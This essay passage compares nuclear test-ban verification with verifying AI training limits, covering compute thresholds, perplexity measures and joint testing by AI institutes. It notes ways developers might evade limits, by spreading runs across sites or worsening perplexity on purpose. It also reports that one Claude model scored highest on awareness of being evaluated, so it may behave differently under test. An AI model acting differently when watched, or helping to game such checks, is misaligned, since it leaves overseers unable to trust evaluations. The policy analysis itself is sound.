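In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports internal measurements of the company's Claude models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to fast progress in algorithms. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP in their laws to decide which models count as frontier models, according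 to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's text. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments.

The analogy with seismology seems weakest here because the relation between compute and capability changes whenever somebody finds a better way to train. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same while people argued about it, so each new measurement brought seismologists closer to one true value.

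Like AI world models, the seismic model needed repeated revision, and the 1958 experts caused trouble by providing no rule for revising it. But unlike a good constant for Balapan, which would have lasted indefinitely, a good constant for compute goes out of date.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may go out of date quickly. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that the training methods new in 2026 make a given amount of compute about three times as effective. If that happened every year, after 18 months the limit would allow a system that would have taken about five times as much compute (3^1.5) at the start, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025, OpenAI used about that much to train gpt-oss-120B, which the draft treaty lists as close to the frontier.

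Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also banning research that would improve the algorithms, which in the seismic case would be like stopping the rock from changing. But monitoring such a ban would rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, whereas inspectors can find a data centre by its size and power supply.

The draft does contain the rule for revision that was missing in 1958. The head of its technical body can change the thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The default therefore favours the older threshold, which algorithmic progress has made too lenient. A government that is ahead in algorithms could refuse to lower it, much as Fedorov refused to reopen the Geneva report. If the threshold instead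 fell automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop it, a government that wanted to keep the older threshold would need the other's agreement.

The forum user backslashN read Anthropic's figures as very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that the effect on treaties depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov is right that the compute requirement matters, because a limit that drifts can still work if dangerous systems need far more compute than it allows. Similarly, monitors of the 150 kt treaty did not need an exact yield to rule out a megaton test.

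Progress also reaches developers unevenly, which creates something very like site bias. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a single FLOP limit lets Anthropic train a more capable model than the others can, just as a single magnitude limit would have allowed bigger tests in Nevada than at Balapan. McCandlish can't see the competitors' data, so his belief is hard to check. To its credit, Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that the legal threshold be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most other developers.

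The parties would also have to agree on which compute to count. Scholefield and colleagues, who regard thresholds as an "initial filter" for risky models, report disagreement over whether to include the compute used after the main training run and to run the system for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification could become much harder if algorithms improve or if developers learn to spread a training run over many places.

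### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a measure

Kaplan was answering Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November, Pachocki had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", under which developers would promise not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

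The same day, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out a bias in the measure. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic splits text into more of them than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and each makes a total error of 1,200 units. If one developer divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the errors per token are 0.92 and 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second developer. (These numbers are invented, but Pachocki did suggest that new capabilities would appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.)

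People at OpenAI quickly answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment probably is easy, because anybody with both tokenisers can count the tokens in a text, whereas the United States had no way to measure Soviet rock without Soviet help. Davidmanheim complained that a rule meant in good faith shouldn't leave the other side to explain why it is unfair. The data are a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own codebase and Anthropic used different data, so outsiders can't convert the two sets of figures to a common scale.

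Kaplan's main objection was that perplexity misses the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage, called pretraining. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Perplexity measure after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
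|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable.

The relation between perplexity and capability also changes over time. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since early 2026 OpenAI's measure has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, so a given improvement in perplexity now seems to correspond to a smaller gain in capability than before.

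Kaplan also worries that a developer could make its perplexity look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training. Customers never see the number, so the developer would lose almost nothing, whereas decoupling a large explosion required digging out an enormous cavity.

OpenAI and Anthropic work in the same country and both say they want a limit, yet within two weeks they were arguing about scale, data and cheating. Their dispute is better evidence for step 3 than any hypothetical negotiation. The companies were also much more open than the United States and the Soviet Union, which promised each other calibration data in 1974 but didn't hand it over until 1988. The companies published their curves twelve days apart.

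| Dispute | Test ban | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which readings count | Stations in the shadow zone | Compute used after the main training run |
| Whether constants carry over | Nevada's relation applied to Kazakhstan | Developers with unequal algorithms, or with different tokens |
| How a cheat might behave | Decoupling in a cavity | Spreading a run over many places, or worsening the perplexity score on purpose |
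| How much error to allow | Half the correction for Soviet rock | A threshold set low in case algorithms improve |
| Who may revise the model | No rule in the 1958 report | Thirty-day changes, then an American or Chinese veto |

### Yield was a single number

A yield estimate is a single number in kilotons, but a world model has to describe many different outcomes, some of which have no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that temperature does. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, while a ten-point gain on a capability index may mean a lot in one place and little in another. Both superpowers knew that 300 kt was twice 150 kt, but nobody can say whether an AI system that scores 149 on such an index is much more dangerous than one that scores 137.

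The parties to the test ban argued about more than one number, since they also disagreed about earthquakes, cavities and geology. This makes the precedent less encouraging for AI. If hostile governments needed three decades to agree on how to estimate a single quantity, they will presumably need longer for several.

Certificates hold up better against Lewis's criticism than limits on compute or perplexity. A certificate for a power grid concerns the chance of a shortfall per hour, which has a clear unit and needs no general scale of capability. The precedent therefore fits best where the AI system has a narrow job and the parties can define harm in physical terms. Nobody has written such a specification for a general-purpose assistant, and the seismic record offers little guidance on how to write one.

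### Nobody can stage a catastrophe

Seismologists settled the correction for Soviet rock because both governments had data from explosions of known yield and eventually shared it. A model of AI disasters cannot be calibrated this way, because nobody will cause a disaster to get the data.

The parties could still calibrate parts of the model. Grid operators record how often power stations fail and how far demand strays from the forecast, and two neighbours could exchange these records as the superpowers exchanged test yields. The combined risk is much harder to confirm. If the certified chance of a shortfall is *p* per hour, the operator needs about 3 ÷ *p* hours without one before it can be 95 percent confident that the true chance is no higher. That is nearly three and a half years for a chance of one in 10,000, and about 340 years for one in a million. Many similar grids running the same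 system would accumulate the hours faster, but the developer would have to leave the system unchanged in the meantime.

Seismology also had limited evidence on decoupling, because nobody ever staged a realistic secret test. Disputes over site bias faded once there were good measurements, but people still argue about decoupling. Governments that share an AI world model should probably expect the same split. They can hope to agree about events that produce frequent data, such as equipment failures, but should plan for lasting disagreement about rare events and deliberate attacks.

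A nuclear device releases the same energy whether or not anyone measures it, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best alignment score of four related Claude models and also the highest score for awareness of being evaluated. Kaplan concedes that the alignment result is preliminary for this reason. Two governments would learn much less from a joint experiment like the one in 1988 if the AI system could tell it was being tested.

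### Whether politics mattered more than models

The test ban plausibly stalled mainly because powerful people did not want it, since both governments had their own reasons to keep testing or to keep inspectors out. Better seismic constants would probably not have produced a complete ban in 1963. If so, a better world model will not bring about an AI agreement that one government opposes.

The best reply is a set of three warnings from arms control in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it.

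The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman warn that access that reassures a rival also shows it where a country is vulnerable. Logs that prove a training run stayed below an agreed limit could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its chips and how its best laboratory works.

Daley warns that as AI tools get better at detecting forbidden runs, they can also get better at extracting secrets from compliance data that looks harmless. A government therefore has to worry about what future tools will find in the data it hands over now.

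The last warning, which Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political decision. Detection limits and measured false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable views, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In 1963 neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a seismologist. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise use any imaginable evasion to justify a technical requirement that no monitor can meet.

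Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

The test ban supports this only in part. CORRTEX did bring a rival's drillers close to the weapon. But better seismometers mostly made agreement easier, because they worked from outside the country, revealed little about weapon design and let the United States ask for fewer inspections. How the loop works for AI depends on whether monitors can check compute without learning much else. Baker considered this a solvable engineering problem, given enough preparation. Daley accepts that researchers have reduced information leaks in small verification tasks, but regards such checking as unproven against a hostile state.

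Gallagher's point that politics and models were not separate answers the objection about politics. Opponents of a ban needed reasons, and they found them in uncertain constants. More certainty would not have changed their aims, but it would have removed an argument that persuaded undecided senators.

Certificates have a small advantage here. A specification states openly how much risk is acceptable, such as one chance in 10,000 per hour, so governments can argue about that figure directly. The American panel of 1977 hid its caution inside a secret correction for Soviet rock. A government could still put its caution into the world model by insisting on absurdly wide ranges, but its rival could see them.

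Daley also warns that the strategic situations may differ. The nuclear powers could accept a rough balance, but if a lead in AI lasted and proved decisive, the leader would have little reason to warn anyone about its training runs, and even a very good world model would not change that.

Daley advises testing doubts before they become political. Teams would try to defeat a monitoring system under conditions agreed in advance, with independent replication and published margins of error, and a panel trusted by all parties would handle the sensitive parts. Something like this might have helped in 1959, when estimates of decoupling rested on theory alone. The Americans tested the theory soon afterwards, but on their own.

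### Joint tests by AI institutes

Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as an example of technical work that came before political agreement. The seismologists took two decades, so Daley wants an AI counterpart to work in short cycles. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

Some governments already test AI systems together. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and six other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of government bodies that evaluate AI. In its first joint exercise, meant mostly to improve testing methods, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent answers. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents.

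The Llama test resembles the seismologists' first trial in 1984, when several centres processed data from the same earthquakes. In both cases, participants could find out whether their methods gave matching results before anything important depended on the answer. Llama was also a sensible choice because anyone can download it, so no institute had to reveal or request a secret.

Soviet and Chinese experts took part in the seismologists' group, but China was not among the founders of the AI network, whose members were mostly American allies and partners. Agreement among friendly governments is useful because it shows that a method is workable, but it does not show that a rival would accept it. The rival may later object that it had no part in choosing the method, as the Soviets objected to the Benioff seismograph.

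AI models are also a more awkward subject to study jointly. Most of the seismologists' events were earthquakes, which embarrassed nobody, but a test of an AI model reflects on the company that made it and often on its country. The nearest equivalent to earthquakes would be old or openly available models, which Chinese and American testers could both examine without revealing anything sensitive.

The institutes have mostly compared scores, while the seismologists worked on the whole chain from recording to bulletin. In a closer counterpart to the seismologists' work, several countries would build a world model of the same simple system, such as a small power grid, from the same records, and then check each other's certificates. They would quickly find out whether they choose the same ranges for demand and the same failure rates. OpenAI and Anthropic could do something similar by measuring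 their models on one shared text. According to 机器之心, both companies have also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to their own staff's, so there may soon be people who could compare the results.
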